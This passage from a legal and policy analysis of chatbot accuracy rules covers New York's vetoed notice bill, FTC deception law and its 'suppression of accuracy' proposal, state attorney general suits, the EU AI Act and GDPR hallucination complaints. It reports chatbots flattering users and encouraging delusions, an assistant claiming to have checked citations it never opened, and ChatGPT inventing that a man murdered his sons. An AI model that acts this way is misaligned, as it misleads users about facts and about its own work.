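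*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the disclosures a state can require. California made licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court also rejected a rule that unlicensed centres announce they had no licence, even though this was a plain fact about the centres themselves. The state had not shown that the problem was more than hypothetical, and a 29-word statement in up to 13 languages could drown out a centre's own message.

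By these standards, an accuracy notice on a general chatbot looks fairly safe. It concerns the company's own product, and many providers already publish one, so they can hardly call it controversial. It takes only a few words, and there is ample evidence that people act on false answers. The company can still add that its chatbot is usually right.

A recent New York case supports this reading. The Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set individual prices. Retailers argued that the disclosure would make their software look dangerous. Judge Jed Rakoff upheld the law under *Zauderer* in October 2025 (opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*, 2025). He reasoned that a true statement does not become controversial merely because a company would prefer not to make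 it, and cited an earlier decision that let New York City require calorie counts on menus. The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, where the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the law in February 2026.

Rakoff's reasoning also shows the AI bill's weak point. He stressed that the pricing statement is always accurate, because sellers must make it only when an algorithm has used personal data to set the price. The AI notice would have appeared on every product, including the dragon story, where "may be inaccurate" is not exactly false but has no clear meaning and prevents no deception. A story is also not commercial speech merely because someone sells the tool that wrote it. The rule could well have failed even the easy test when applied to fiction.

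That would not necessarily have invalidated the whole law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a challenger who wants a law struck down entirely on free-speech grounds must weigh its unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. Ordinary chatbots and search assistants would probably have made up much of what the bill covered, so a court could have protected the makers of fiction tools and left the law in force for other products.

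The industry's best precedent comes from Colorado, which required social media platforms to show warnings to minors. A federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, as Goldman (2025) describes in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional*. The judge found that the message was not purely factual and uncontroversial, and also relied on the platforms' own right to expression, according to AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State Sponsored Speech*. Colorado dropped its appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by WLF, a legal foundation that had filed a brief against the law. The ruling does not bind courts in New York, and the effects of social media on young people are far more disputed than whether chatbots make mistakes. The ruling would help a chatbot company more if a court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's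 own expression.

Courts have ruled both ways on related New York disclosure laws. In August 2026, the Second Circuit struck down a New York City law that made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' details. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the law required the apps to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. An accuracy notice does not have this problem. The same month, a federal judge rejected X's challenge to a state law on disclosing content-moderation policies (Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*).

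### What the industry and the governor objected to

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, wrote to oppose the May 2025 version. It called the warning requirements vague and said the definition of AI was so broad that the label would apply to "a huge swath of technologies and businesses". It also raised First Amendment concerns. The June amendments changed the wording of the notice but not the definition of AI, so the complaint about breadth still applied to the bill that reached Hochul.

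In August 2026, a second trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked for a veto (CCIA, 2026). It reasonably asked what counted as an "instance" and how an audio product could "display" anything. But it also objected to the words "inappropriate" and "consistently apprise", which the Assembly had removed 14 months earlier. It used the second phrase to argue that companies might have to play an audio warning before every response, but the final text gave much less reason to worry about that.

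CCIA also overstated the law when it claimed that courts permit mandatory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. Courts upheld mandatory calorie counts and pricing statements under the easier test without such proof, and CCIA's source for the claim is a think-tank commentary.

Financial companies had a more practical complaint. The American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), another request for a veto, described the bill as a "one-size-fits-all notice" for very different products. The council predicted, without offering evidence, that customers would either stop noticing the warning or start to distrust correct information about their accounts. CCIA also warned that people would stop noticing it, and cited research on cookie banners and hospital alarms. The comparison is loose because banners and alarms interrupt people, unlike a line under a text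 box.

Hochul used similar language in her veto. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that this bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that ignored context and could raise "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". Campbell reports that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her on the bill, which may help explain why expressive content featured so prominently. On 13 November, a week before the veto, NetChoice had sued New York over its social media warning law (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*), so the state was already about to defend one warning law in court. Hochul does not mention the suit in the reported parts of her statement.

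Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on wording "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms". He was partly right, because the final text let each company choose its own words and layout. But Hochul's complaint was about which products needed a notice, and the bill had no flexibility on that.

Governor Hochul could have dealt with such a problem by signing the bill on condition that lawmakers amend it the following year, as New York governors often do. She did this with at least five of the 40 bills she signed in the same batch, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026), but she vetoed this one and 20 others. The bill had passed with well over the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto, but Vanel told Campbell that he hoped for a compromise in 2027. He said that if he and Hochul agreed that some disclosure was important, they could discuss how to do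 it.

### What a narrower bill could fix

The dispute over fiction is the easiest to resolve. A new bill could cover only services that companies offer to the public as sources of information. It would have to identify these services by how companies present them, because a general chatbot can both write a sonnet and explain a tax rule. A notice under the sonnet would be pointless, but the service's factual answers would justify it.

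Lawmakers could also answer the drafting complaints with simple changes. They could borrow the "same medium" rule from the pricing act, so that a phone bot would speak its notice, and specify that once per call is enough. They could count one violation per user per year and restore the cap on the total.

The American Fintech Council went further and asked for exemptions for internal tools, productivity software and ordinary customer service in areas that other laws already regulate. The case for exempting internal tools is reasonable, since an employer can train its staff, although lawyers' experience shows that training often fails. Exempting customer service seems a mistake. People who ask a bank's bot about a fee are especially likely to believe a wrong answer, because they have good reason to assume that the bank knows its own fees. It would make more sense to exempt replies copied straight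 from a record and keep the notice for replies that a model composes.

No matter how lawmakers redrafted the bill, they could not answer the council's complaint that "may be inaccurate" gives users little idea of when to be careful. That would take signals attached to individual answers. A law requiring them would be harder to defend under *Zauderer*, because a company would have to publish an uncertain judgement about each answer instead of a settled fact about its product.

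A narrower law would also change less, because it would apply mainly to general chatbots, and several of the largest already carry a notice. The gains would come from covering products like Grok, placing notices better and making it harder for providers to remove them later. Those gains would be useful, but small for a law that might spend years in court or be blocked by federal attempts to override state AI laws.

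### Laws that target other false impressions

Most state chatbot laws deal with identity. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a February 2026 comparison of state and federal proposals, uses "transparency" to mean telling users that they are dealing with an AI. Its other headings include age checks, data protection and professional licensing, but not accuracy.

The existing identity laws apply in different situations. California's 2019 law requires disclosure only when someone uses a bot to knowingly deceive a person in order to encourage a sale or influence an election. Utah's law covers suppliers who use generative AI with consumers in connection with a transaction. Colorado passed a broader law requiring companies to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, but it was not yet in force at the start of 2026, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their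 Crosshairs*. Maine also has a disclosure law (MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*).

An identity disclosure is easier to defend than New York's notice because it is either true or false in any conversation, whatever the subject. But it corrects a different mistake, which is taking a machine for a person. People who open ChatGPT already know they are talking to a machine, and the medical experiments by Shekar and colleagues suggest that knowing this does not make them warier of a bad answer.

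Other bills introduced for 2026 resembled New York's but did not clearly address accuracy. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes an Illinois proposal, SB 2995, that concerns disclosure of certain uses of AI to communicate with consumers or sell to them. A Massachusetts proposal, H 81, would put a conspicuous disclosure on generative AI systems themselves, an approach similar to New York's, but Steptoe's summary ties the disclosure to AI-generated content and does not mention accuracy. Such trackers summarize each bill in a line or two, so they might omit an accuracy requirement that is part of a broader bill.

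California has taken a different approach. It already barred people from using titles and phrases that falsely imply a health care licence, and AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI. The bans cover both the companies' advertising and what their systems tell users. A company may not present its chatbot's advice as coming from a licensed human professional, for instance by calling the chatbot "Dr. Lee, MD". Each use of a prohibited term can count as a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can pursue it. Other states are adopting similar bans, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

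AB 489 avoids much of the compelled-speech problem because it forbids a false claim instead of requiring a true one, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It also does not restrict most fiction, since a doctor in a novel does not offer the reader care. A companion chatbot that plays a therapist for a lonely user would be a harder case.

AB 489 removes one cue of authority, the professional title. It is uncertain how much harm this prevents, because the "doctor" label in Shekar and colleagues' study did not significantly raise trust in inaccurate answers. A chatbot that openly calls itself an AI can still tell someone with a dangerous headache, in a calm and expert tone, to lie down in a dark room. AB 489 does not prohibit that answer as long as nothing in it implies a licence.

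## When does a confident wrong answer count as deception in the United States?

New York's bill would have required companies to publish a warning, whereas a much older federal law holds them responsible for the claims they choose to make. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against AI companies as it does against other businesses. Most confident wrong answers do not break this law, because it concerns what a company leads people to believe about its product. A company can break it by advertising a false accuracy figure, but not merely because its AI system invents people's birthdays.

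### How the FTC decides what is deceptive

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be *material*, which means likely to affect what people do or decide about the product.

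The FTC does not have to find anyone the claim actually deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes, and the company's motive is irrelevant. Under the 1983 statement, the claim only has to mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The company also needs a "reasonable basis" for its claims, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). An accuracy figure that a marketing team made up would therefore be a problem even if it later proved correct.

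How much the FTC must prove depends on how openly a company makes a claim. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, explains the distinctions in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. If a company states a claim outright, the FTC presumes it matters to buyers. If the company only implies the claim, the FTC can rely on its own reading when the meaning is reasonably clear from the advertisement. Otherwise, it needs evidence of how consumers understood the claim, such as a survey. Boasts that ordinary people do not take seriously count as *puffery*, which is legal.

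### An advertised accuracy figure

An accuracy figure is the easiest claim to challenge, because it is explicit and anyone with the right data can test it. Two of the following cases turned on such a figure, and DoNotPay's turned on a comparison with lawyers:

| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The figures were probably inaccurate | Settlement with Texas, September 2024 |
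| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | The company never tested whether its output matched a lawyer's | FTC order, January 2025 |
| Workado | 98% accuracy in detecting AI-written text | Independent testing found 53% on general text | FTC order, August 2025 |

On 1,000 pieces of text, 98% accuracy means 20 mistakes and 53% means 470, while tossing a coin would produce about 500. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was trained to classify academic writing, while the company marketed the tool for text of many kinds. A detector that is accurate on one kind of text can be inaccurate on another, so an accuracy figure may mislead if the company doesn't say what kind of text it tested, even if the test was honest. The order bars Workado from making claims without reliable evidence about how well its detector works, but it did not impose a fine.

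Pieces sold software that summarized patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe errors in n summaries would be 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. Reviewers would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before they could be 95% confident that the rate was lower. They would also need to agree on what "severe" means.

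Texas attorney general Ken Paxton brought the Pieces case under the state's consumer law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to define any accuracy measure it advertises, explain how it calculates the measure, and tell customers about its products' known limitations. These terms also address figures that are true but misleading, which a ban on false figures would not cover.

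Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model answered correctly. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions right, abstains on 72 and answers 8 wrongly, its rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. A company could truthfully advertise "a 10% hallucination rate", and most buyers would probably conclude that one answer in ten is wrong. But 8 of the 28 answers the model gave are wrong, or 29%. If the company published the definition alongside the figure, a careful hospital or law firm could at least discover the difference.

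In a joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), three digital-rights groups similarly recommend using benchmark results as evidence for claims that developers already make. The groups think benchmarks still have too many flaws for the law to require companies to publish their scores. That seems right for now, though it means a company can avoid having to substantiate a figure by not advertising one.

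### An implied promise of reliability

Few of the largest providers advertise an accuracy rate for their chatbots. They are more likely to suggest reliability, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. The slogans the FTC has quoted include "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", according to Sayyed, who considers much of this language puffery.

DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer", which sounds like a slogan, but it also told customers that the service would generate "perfectly valid legal documents". A customer could reasonably take this as a promise that the documents would work, and the company could have tested it by having lawyers review a sample. The FTC alleged that the company had done no such testing and had not retained lawyers to check the output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers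 about the service's limits. It may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

An implied promise is easier to challenge when it is tied to a particular task. The slogan "An expert in your pocket" is vague. If a company instead advertised its chatbot as a tax expert, showed it completing a return and didn't mention errors, the FTC would have a much better case.

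Providers' best defence is that they warn users. ICLE quotes warnings from six of them, including OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic warns in its terms that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate. ICLE argues that such specific warnings outweigh broad marketing claims. However, most of its examples come from terms of service, and both the FTC and Sayyed hold that a disclaimer buried there cannot correct a prominent contrary impression. The warning under the chat box is easier to find, so it gives providers a better argument.

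About a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trusted AI summaries, which would be a significant minority under the 1983 statement. But they were not American, and nobody asked them whether a company's advertising had given them that belief. To win a case on an implied promise, the FTC would probably need a survey of Americans who had seen the product's own advertisements and warnings.

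### A single false answer

If ChatGPT invents someone's birthday, OpenAI has not made a claim about ChatGPT. ICLE therefore concludes that disagreement with one answer would not ordinarily establish a violation. It adds that an agency judging chatbots answer by answer would have to decide whether an enormous number of statements are true.

The First Amendment is another obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that false statements lose constitutional protection simply because they are false. Governments can still punish fraud, but they must prove more than falsity. ICLE regards chatbot answers as protected expression, while Sayyed more cautiously notes that the Supreme Court has not decided the constitutional status of choices about AI training and output.

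Some single answers could still meet the test. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that an account has no overdraft fee, the bank has made a false statement about its own product, on a point that obviously matters to the customer. It should make no difference that a language model composed the sentence. (Whether the customer can recover the money is a separate question of liability.)

A false answer about what the system has just done may also count as deception. Sayyed proposes limiting deception cases against AI companies to what an investigator can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it identified or followed a stated constraint. Suppose a company advertises that its assistant checks every legal citation against a court database. If the assistant reports that it has checked a citation but never opened the database, the advertisement is false, even if the cited case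 exists. One such failure might be a software fault, but repeated failures would look like deception.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC's cases against Workado and DoNotPay concerned what the companies claimed their products could do. In July 2026, the agency proposed also treating some choices developers make in training their models as deceptive. It drafted the proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), to carry out an instruction in President Trump's December 2025 executive order. Both sitting commissioners voted to publish it for comment.

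According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC starts from the premise that AI companies have marketed their systems, openly or by implication, as aiming for the best answer possible within technical and resource limits. Consumers reasonably believe this and act on it. If a company secretly trains a model to put another goal ahead of a correct answer, that belief is false and the company has deceived them.

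The FTC gives the example of a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in a factual answer. Suppose a user asks what share of a country's engineers in 1900 were women, and the developer has trained the model to give a higher figure than the records support. Under the proposal, this would be legal only if the developer told users.

A developer whose goal for an AI system differs from what users would expect would have to tell them so very clearly. The FTC rules out disclosures buried in terms of service and considers a single notice that later disappears into fine print unlikely to be enough. The further the goal is from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the disclosure must plainly dispel the idea that the developer designed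 the system to give the most accurate answer. "AI can make mistakes" would fail that standard, since it suggests that the system is designed to be accurate and sometimes falls short.

The FTC has little evidence for its assumptions about what consumers believe. It cites a Forbes article for the claim that users accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed points out that this may be evidence that people rely on the answers, but not of what they think the developer trained the model to do. People might rely on a chatbot while expecting its developer to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes that systems pursue several goals and that this often matches what consumers expect. Italy's AGCM left a similar gap in its evidence when it assumed that people who see no warning trust the answers completely.

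The proposal is also one-sided. Its examples concern equity and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts certain refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed objects that an undisclosed safety refusal frustrates a user's request just as an undisclosed political goal does, so the FTC should either treat both as deceptive or show that consumers expect one and not the other. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that the FTC would punish developers whose views differ from the government's. It also argues that the policy would apply to Anthropic's practice of sending some Fable 5 questions to less capable models on safety grounds. That example is weaker because the footnote might well exempt the practice.

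Critics also dispute what "accuracy" means. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build AI systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that there is no unaltered model to go back to, because pretraining produces a system that is unfit for many useful tasks and every later step involves human choices. They call accuracy "incoherent" as a standard for a language model as a whole. This is true of advice about a marriage or a draft of a speech, but it goes too far for factual questions, where tests such as SimpleQA measure accuracy. Sayyed more sensibly accepts accuracy as a standard for facts but rejects it for advice, opinion and creative work.

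The three groups have a stronger objection to the disclosure. As the dispute over New York's bill showed, the government can most easily require companies to publish facts that are not controversial. Announcing that one has put ideology ahead of accuracy is closer to a confession. The groups would prefer that companies publish standardized fact sheets about models, or the *system prompt*, which is the set of instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any conversation starts. A system prompt already exists, so publishing it does not require the company to characterize its own values. But neither the system prompt nor the disclosure the FTC wants would reveal how often the model guesses.

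### Can the exception for hallucinations protect a company that knows its product guesses?

The FTC's proposal excludes ordinary hallucinations. According to the proposal, as quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor, wrong answers that result from technological limits do not "in and of themselves" raise a problem under Section 5. Sayyed approves of this exception and would expand it. The exception is sensible insofar as no company can build a model that knows everything, and a law against every error would effectively ban chatbots.

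But the exception assumes that an error comes from either a technical limit or a design decision, and many hallucinations come from both. A technical limit explains why a model cannot reliably give Adam Kalai's birthday, but it does not fully explain why the model invents one, because developers can largely control how readily a model guesses.

The FTC's reasoning could therefore apply to guessing. Suppose a developer finds that a version of its model that often abstains makes far fewer errors but scores slightly lower on a public leaderboard, and it releases the version that guesses. If users believe that the system aims for the best possible answer, and the best answer to a question it cannot answer is "I don't know", the developer has put its ranking ahead of what they expect without telling them. That fits the FTC's description of steering about as well as the example of historical injustices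 does. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), advises companies to consider whether their public statements about accuracy match what they design their models to optimize. If a developer optimizes for leaderboard scores, the two might not match.

The developer could reasonably reply that guesses are sometimes right, so a model that abstains more often also gives fewer right answers. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may prefer a guess to nothing. This justifies offering the guess, but not presenting it as a fact. A model can qualify a guess, as in "possibly 1998", although it will not always identify which answers need qualifying.

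A company's knowledge matters most when the company makes a claim. The FTC does not have to prove knowledge, but a company whose own tests show that a quarter of its tax answers are wrong has no reasonable basis for advertising those answers as reliable. The exception would not help the company, because the false statement is in the advertisement. Even under the proposal, the words "in and of themselves" allow such a case.

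A company that knows the same thing, makes no promises and displays "AI can make mistakes" would probably avoid liability for deception. The FTC could argue that this notice is a half-truth, since the same words would be accurate for a product that gets one answer in a thousand wrong. To win, it would have to show that users take the notice to mean that mistakes are rare, and that knowing the true rate would change their behaviour. Both are plausible, but the FTC has not said it intends to bring such a case.

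The FTC would also have trouble proving the cases it does want to bring. The Cato Institute asks how the agency would tell a hallucination from a political agenda, and whether companies could escape liability by calling an output a mistake. It would help to ask the model the same question several times. Guesses about an unknown fact tend to vary, as the three dates for Kalai's birthday did, whereas a deliberate distortion should skew the answers the same way each time. Errors in the training text can also skew answers consistently, so investigators would still need the company's training records.

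### The claim to override state laws

Trump's executive order asked the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides, or *preempts*, state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs. The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The FTC reasons that companies might change accurate results to avoid liability for disparate impact (disadvantaging a protected group, even unintentionally) and then hide the change from users. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law impliedly preempts such a law to the extent that they conflict.

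Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the Colorado law does not do this. From January 2027, it will cover automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Developers will have to supply documentation, and organizations using the tools will have to notify the people affected. The law also allocates fault in discrimination cases under existing state law.

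Even if Colorado did require altered outputs, a company could obey both Colorado's law and Section 5 by altering them and telling its users. The FTC accepts that a clear disclosure prevents deception, so Sayyed argues that the claimed conflict fails on the FTC's own logic. ICLE likewise knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.

The precedent that the FTC cites is a poor fit. *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988) concerned natural gas, an industry that Congress had placed under detailed federal control, whereas Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices that has long operated alongside state consumer laws. A policy statement is also a weak basis for overriding state law. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out an order against Comcast from the FCC, the communications regulator, that relied partly on a policy statement, because such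 statements do not give an agency power that Congress has withheld.

These objections come from groups that otherwise disagree about regulating AI. ICLE would like uniform national rules. The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that state laws like Colorado's threaten free speech, but doubts that Section 5 is the right tool against them. EPIC supports state AI laws and wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that complying with those laws cannot be deceptive, because reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law. That argument goes a little too far, since a company could comply fully with Colorado's law and still lie in its advertising about how its product works.

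Sayyed wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of TechFreedom, the technology think tank that hosts the comment. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) responded for the organization in *Comments of TechFreedom*.

A law like New York's vetoed bill should be safe even under the FTC's theory, because an accuracy notice doesn't change the model's answers and gives users true information about them.

The Federal Register still listed the policy statement as a proposal on 31 August 2026, a month after the comment period closed. Even a final version would only announce how the FTC intends to apply Section 5, and courts would decide whether it was right. *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, calls a policy statement the agency's least binding tool. It also notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The exception is an ordinary case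 about a company that claimed its conversational AI could replace human customer service staff.

### What the state attorneys general allege

State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer laws, many of them modelled on the FTC Act, without the FTC's permission. They have focused on different outputs from the FTC. In December 2025, dozens of them warned leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might break state law. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear. The attorneys general were especially worried about chatbots that had encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they were not delusional. They asked the companies to allow independent audits and notify people exposed to harmful outputs.

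The letter created no new duties, but the attorneys general started from the harm, whereas the FTC's proposal considers why an output is wrong and excuses technical limits. If a chatbot assures a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him, the effect on him is the same whether its training rewarded agreement, it lost track of a long conversation, or both.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's October report on the suits, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

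Only the allegation about medical advice is mainly about accuracy. The one about delusions also concerns authority, because a calm, fluent confirmation can make a false belief seem reasonable to someone who already holds it. But the deception that the states allege is about safety, which may be an easier case to make. OpenAI can answer a complaint about accuracy by pointing to its notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but a parent who reads that notice would expect errors in homework, not encouragement of self-harm. Under the federal test, claims about safety are also presumed to matter to consumers.

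The states will still have to identify what OpenAI told the public about safety and show that it was misleading. Harmful conversations can help prove that a safety claim was false, but not that OpenAI made it. OpenAI's reply mostly concerns young users, and age-specific protections would do little for an adult who gets dangerous medical advice.

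## What do EU law and Singapore's guidelines ask providers to tell users?

The EU's AI Act does not require the provider of an ordinary chatbot to tell users that its answers may be wrong. Its disclosure rules for chatbots are about telling users that they are talking to an AI, and its accuracy rules cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. EU data protection law applies a duty of accuracy to chatbots, but only for information about people. Singapore's voluntary guidelines ask for a fuller explanation than either law requires.

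### The AI Act's duties

The first paragraph of article 50, reproduced in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The exception is when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines, and the law firm Reed Smith, in *Always read the label*, expects that general chatbots and help-desk assistants will not qualify for it.

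The second paragraph requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin. The mark would be the same whether an answer was right or wrong. The rest of the article covers matters such as deepfakes and emotion recognition, and doesn't require a statement about accuracy.

Accuracy is a legal requirement only for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires them to be appropriately accurate, and their providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* summarizes. Under article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. The provider of a system that examines photographs of moles might have to state what share of melanomas the system detects, and warn that it is less accurate on blurred pictures.

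Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the act calls automation bias. This is the only one of these duties that addresses overreliance directly. Awareness may not be enough, though, since the lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee presumably knew about the problem too.

Patients may never see this information. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that instructions for use are meant to inform the deployer, a term that excludes anyone using a system for personal purposes. A hospital that buys the mole checker gets the accuracy figures, but its patients see them only if the hospital passes them on.

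The figures could also mislead the hospital, because the act does not prescribe a metric for each kind of system. In the Oxford-led trial of medical chatbots, the models were far better at naming conditions on their own than people were when using them. If a provider declared only the model's own score, the hospital would learn little about how patients would fare when using it.

Developers of general-purpose models must separately document what their models can and cannot do. They owe this documentation to regulators and to companies that build products on the models, so it does not reach chatbot users either.

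### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU delayed them by amending the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many of the duties had been due to begin six days later. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and 12 months for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

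The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that the identity rule still applies from its original date of 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to SAIG's summary of the political agreement.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Concerns accuracy? | Applies from |
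|---|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure (article 50) | The user | No | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content (article 50) | Anyone with suitable detection software | No | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for existing systems |
| Declaring accuracy levels (articles 13 and 15) | The deployer | Yes | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Making overseers aware of overreliance (article 14) | The deployer's staff | Indirectly | Same as above |

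### A medical question to an ordinary chatbot

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a general chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and it wrongly says there is no risk. Under the AI Act, the provider must make clear that she is talking to an AI and mark the text as machine-generated, but it does not have to tell her how often the chatbot gets such questions right, or even that it sometimes gets them wrong.

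The accuracy duties would apply if the chatbot were high-risk. In medicine, this depends mainly on whether the provider intends it to be a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, although Annex III also lists systems for emergency triage. Under the act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's advertising and sales material, so a company that promoted its chatbot as a way to get a diagnosis would find it hard to argue that the chatbot was only a general assistant.

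A company that promises nothing about medicine can answer the same question without taking on the high-risk duties, however many people ask it. American deception law has a similar gap, since a company that advertises no accuracy figure does not have to substantiate one. The woman in Lyon faces the same danger whether or not the company invited her question. Still, the distinction makes some sense, because a provider cannot test a general chatbot for every possible use, and a firm that sells a diagnostic tool invites more trust.

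Even a chatbot that counts as a medical device would have until August 2028 to comply. The accuracy duties might also change before then, because the amended act allows the Commission to limit some high-risk requirements where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

The AI Act leaves EU consumer and data protection law in place, so AGCM could obtain accuracy notices from chatbot providers under Italian consumer law even though the AI Act does not require them. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for defective products, is also separate from the AI Act.

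### The accuracy principle in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires this data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company that controls the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that is inaccurate given the purposes for which the company processes it.

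This rule can cover a chatbot's statements about a named person, but not its statements about ibuprofen. EU law therefore gives people a clearer claim when a chatbot gets their birthday wrong than when it misinforms them about their medicine.

Noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, filed its first complaint about hallucinations with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given wrong dates for the person's birthday instead of responding that it lacked the information. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identified the public figure as Max Schrems, noyb's founder.

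Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. It argued that this would interfere with the public's right to information about a public figure. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to tell Schrems what data it held about him or where the data came from. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to know both.

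The second complaint concerns a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), he has never been accused of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap it gave between the two boys was close to the real one. These details would make the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

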